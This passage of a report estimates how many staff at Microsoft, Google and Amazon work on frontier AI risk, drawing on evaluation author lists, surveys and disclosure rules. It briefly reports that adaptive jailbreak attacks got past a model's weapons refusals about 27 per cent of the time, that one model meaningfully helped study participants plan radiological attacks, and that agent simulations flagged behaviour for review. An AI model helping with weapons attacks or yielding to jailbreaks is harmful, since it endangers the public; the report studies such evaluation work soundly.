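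Part-time work is even harder to find this way. A Responsible AI Champion at Microsoft might have the title "senior software engineer" and not mention the Champion role in their profile. Someone who writes test questions about pathogens may prefer not to disclose that work publicly.

### Names on evaluations and model reports

Author lists are better evidence, because they connect people to specific work. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested one of Amazon's reasoning models for the three dangerous capabilities that Amazon tracks, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The paper lists eight authors under the name "Amazon Nova Responsible AI".

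Seven people wrote the company's previous evaluation, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Five of them were also among the eight, so the two papers name ten different people. One of the ten, Spyros Matsoukas, was thanked for feedback in the first paper and listed as an author of the second. Whether a contributor is counted can therefore depend on whether the company lists them as an author or only thanks them.

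Many people who were not authors also contributed. For Nova 2.0 Lite, chemistry experts assembled pictures of 105 chemicals and wrote questions to test whether the model would recognise the dangerous ones. Nemesys Insights ran a study with nearly 800 participants to see whether the model helped people plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. METR reviewed Amazon's tests of automated AI research. The count is eight if it includes only authors and more than 800 if it includes everyone who took part, most of whom were probably study participants with no job at Amazon.

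*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), a technical report, has a much longer list of names. To be listed as a contributor, someone had to work in the Nova programme for at least a fifth of its duration and have a measurable effect on a model or service. Abhinav Mohanty, who co-wrote both frontier evaluations, appears in the same list as people who did quite different work. The time requirement also excludes specialists who joined briefly. If the programme lasted 15 months, for example, a biologist who spent two months testing the models wouldn't qualify.

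Microsoft provides less than this for its general-purpose model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model, lists its author only as "The Microsoft AI Team". The internal testers were safety researchers and annotators recruited from outside the company, and Microsoft doesn't give the number of either. Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors did further tests.

The amount of testing gives a rough idea of the labour involved. The internal testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each a conversation of 5 to 10 turns in which they tried to get the model to break a rule. Assuming 230 working days a year, this would take slightly less than one person-year at ten scenarios a day, or almost five at two a day. But the scenarios covered 25 policy categories, and most of the categories Microsoft reports results for, such as hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, are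 not frontier risks. Only part of those one to five person-years could have gone to testing for weapons or cyberattack risks.

No comparable recent list of Google's frontier evaluators turned up. A list of authors from its safety papers would be useful, but it would need careful sorting, because academics often co-author papers with company researchers and some authors will have left since. It would also over-represent people whose job is to publish. A company has good reasons not to publish detailed tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, so the people who do the most sensitive work may be the least likely to appear on the list.

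### Surveys and counts of the whole field

Outsiders can also ask the companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, assessed eight leading AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). It sent them a survey that included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies don't have to answer, but Fortune (2025) reported that four of the five American companies did, all except Meta.

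The survey is of limited use here because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) did not grade Microsoft or Amazon. It graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Google takes part only through DeepMind, so a staff number from DeepMind might omit Google's trust and safety teams, and it would depend on DeepMind's own definition of safety work. The institute's final result is a set of letter grades, and a company could get a good grade for safety frameworks whatever the size of its team.

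*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates the size of the field by adding up the approximate number of FTE at each organisation in a spreadsheet of known organisations. It counts about 600 FTE at 70 technical organisations, an average of fewer than nine each, and about 500 more in non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

These numbers show that AI safety can be defined much more narrowly than Microsoft defines responsible AI. If all of the roughly 408 people in Microsoft's community had been full-time technical safety researchers, they would have equalled more than two-thirds of the world total for 2025. A count of the AI safety field would probably exclude most of them.

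A field count can also miss people who do relevant work. A security engineer who checks whether a model can write malware might not describe this as AI safety research, and whoever compiles the count might not know about the engineer. The problem is greatest for large companies, where the work is spread over many departments, and much smaller for an institute with ten researchers.

### A minimum and a maximum for each company

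These sources can at least set a minimum and a maximum for each company. The minimum is the number of its people named on frontier evaluations or related safety research. The maximum is the total size of the teams whose duties include frontier risk, counting everyone in them as if they worked on it. Both are headcounts because none of the sources gives the hours these people spend on frontier work.

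Amazon has the clearest minimum, at eight people in January 2026. This assumes that all eight authors were employees and that each did some of the frontier work, though a senior author may have contributed only a few days. The minimum would be ten if the two people named only on the 2025 paper still did this work. The maximum is unknown because Amazon hasn't published the size of its Nova responsible-AI group or of the security teams that help with its tests. It hasn't published a responsible-AI total either, so the share can't be calculated.

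For Google, the only usable number is the roughly 90 people in the AI Responsibility team in August 2026, not all of whom test for weapons risks. The sizes of DeepMind's other safety teams are unknown, so 90 isn't a maximum for the company. Dividing it by Alphabet's 5,924 AI workers wouldn't give a meaningful share, because the 90 includes some people who shouldn't be counted and omits others who should.

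Microsoft has no named frontier evaluators in these sources, and the size of its AI Red Team is unknown. The best available maximum comes from subtraction. At about the end of 2023, the community had roughly 408 members, including about 140 Champions. If none of the Champions did frontier work, at most 268 members did:

408 − 140 = 268

This would be about two-thirds of the community, which is far too high to be realistic because most of the community's groups have other main tasks. But the public record fits five people working on frontier risk in Microsoft's community as well as it fits 100. The calculation also leaves out anyone who did this work elsewhere in the company.

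| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | No names found | No names found | 8 authors (January 2026) |
| Maximum | About 268 in the community (end of 2023), if no Champion did frontier work | About 90 in one team (August 2026); none for the company | Unknown |
| Responsible-AI total | About 408 (end of 2023) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Share on frontier risk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

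The numbers in the table can't be used to rank the companies. Amazon's figure counts eight people who co-wrote one paper, Google's counts all 90 members of a mixed team, and Microsoft's counts the 268 people left after removing one group from a company-wide total. Amazon could have more frontier specialists than Google, or far fewer.

### Frontier work under other job titles

A company might have few frontier specialists among its responsible-AI staff but many elsewhere. At Amazon, for example, internal cybersecurity teams ran the human tests of Nova Premier's ability to help with cyberattacks. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, they tried to get the model to write malware that security software wouldn't detect. They also gave it old versions of open-source programs to see whether it could find flaws that developers had since fixed. This is frontier-risk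 work, but a count of Amazon's "responsible AI" staff would probably miss the people who did it.

The same may be true at Microsoft. OpenAI thanked "Microsoft's safety teams" for helping to deploy its o1 model safely, but didn't identify the teams. Microsoft also says that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on finding security threats to AI agents. It notes that agents can increase the risk of losing effective control of a system, so some of these engineers may now do work that reduces a frontier risk. But attending a workshop doesn't make someone a frontier specialist, so adding all 3,000 to the total would be misleading.

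Staff with other titles add more to a headcount than to working time. If 20 security testers each spend two weeks on a new model, they add 20 people to the count of those who have worked on frontier risk but less than one FTE, assuming 46 working weeks in a year. The argument is therefore strong against the claim that a company has only a handful of people with relevant skills, but weaker against the claim that few people do this work as their main job.

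It also barely changes how to read the published totals. If Microsoft's frontier testers are mostly in security teams outside the responsible-AI community, an even smaller share of the "over 400" works on frontier risk.

### Selling other companies' models

Microsoft could argue that it needs fewer specialists because partners such as OpenAI have already tested many of the most capable models it sells. In its 2024 report, Microsoft described its own rules and OpenAI's alignment research and preparedness framework as the foundation for safely deploying the two companies' technologies. Repeating all of OpenAI's tests would have been expensive, although a second team might have found something the first missed.

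This argument doesn't apply to MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model Microsoft AI released in June 2026. Microsoft trained it from scratch, without using the outputs of other companies' models, and no partner was responsible for finding out whether it could help with a weapon. In Microsoft's tests, it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks.

Microsoft AI wrote in the technical report that structured tests of dangerous capabilities, and of how much the model helps people to cause harm, were "out of scope for this release". Microsoft did test whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike a dangerous-capability test, that doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals. People can sometimes get past refusals. In Microsoft's tests, attacks that adapted to the model's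 answers succeeded about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 32 per cent for three models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't add any results. It refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations.

There may be a good reason for leaving these tests out. Microsoft's frontier framework applies to models that certain laws treat as frontier models, and MAI-Thinking-1 may be too small. A common way to estimate the computing used to train a model is to multiply six by the number of active parameters (the learned numbers that the model uses for each piece of text) and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. For MAI-Thinking-1's base model, this gives

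6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times as many as MAI-Thinking-1's earlier training used. The reinforcement learning that followed is unlikely to have brought the total to this level, because it would have had to use roughly 13 times as much computing as the earlier training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and later training could have brought MAI-Thinking-1 closer to that threshold.

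The omission therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft broke its own rules or lacked the staff to run the tests. Microsoft may have run some tests that it didn't report. But MAI-Thinking-1 makes it harder to argue that Microsoft can leave this work to its partners, and the argument will probably get weaker. Microsoft AI plans to train at larger scales, and The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* notes that Microsoft can now move its own products, and some of its customers, to its own models. Each customer who moves switches from a model that a partner has tested to one that Microsoft has to test itself.

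Amazon and Google also have to test the models they train themselves.

### Headcount and the quality of the work

A small team can do a lot with automated tests. Krishna and colleagues used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and 40 hacking challenges. A few engineers could rerun all of these for the next model. A rival that employed 50 people to do the same tests by hand would have a larger headcount and probably worse results.

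Other tests need many more people. The study with nearly 800 participants found that Nova 2.0 Lite meaningfully helped people plan radiological attacks by improving the scientific and technical parts of the plans. Nemesys Insights still judged the model below Amazon's overall threshold, and Amazon responded by improving its filters and monitoring. Multiple-choice questions alone might not have revealed this problem. An outside firm ran the study, so we can infer almost nothing from Amazon's headcount about the company's ability to find the problem.

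Automation also creates work for people. Other models flagged something for review in 56 of 100 simulations of Nova Premier working in groups of AI agents. The evaluators then had to decide whether any of the behaviour crossed one of Amazon's thresholds, and concluded that none did. With too few reviewers, a company might rush these decisions or run fewer simulations.

Good outside reviewers can find weaknesses unrelated to team size. When METR assessed Nova Premier, it noted that content filters had been on during some tests. It recommended repeating some of those tests with the filters off, because filters could hide what the model was able to do. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR information to help rule out that its tests had seriously underestimated the model. METR based its conclusion mainly on results from Amazon, so it still depended on Amazon's staff to run the tests well.

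Headcount is therefore a poor measure of quality, but it still matters because a company needs its own specialists to work with outside evaluators. Published evaluations are better evidence of what a team has achieved, while staff numbers can help show whether the company could do the same work on several models at once.

### Whether companies have to disclose their safety staff

The main rules for frontier developers in the EU and California don't appear to require companies to publish how many people work on safety. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to assign responsibility for severe risks and to give those responsible enough resources, including staff. Companies describe how they manage these risks in documents for the EU's AI Office, and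 publish summaries where necessary. The code doesn't set a minimum number of staff or ask for a public headcount.

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new frontier models before or when they release them. Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The framework must also cover internal governance, but a company can meet this requirement by describing who makes decisions and how, without saying how many people run the tests.
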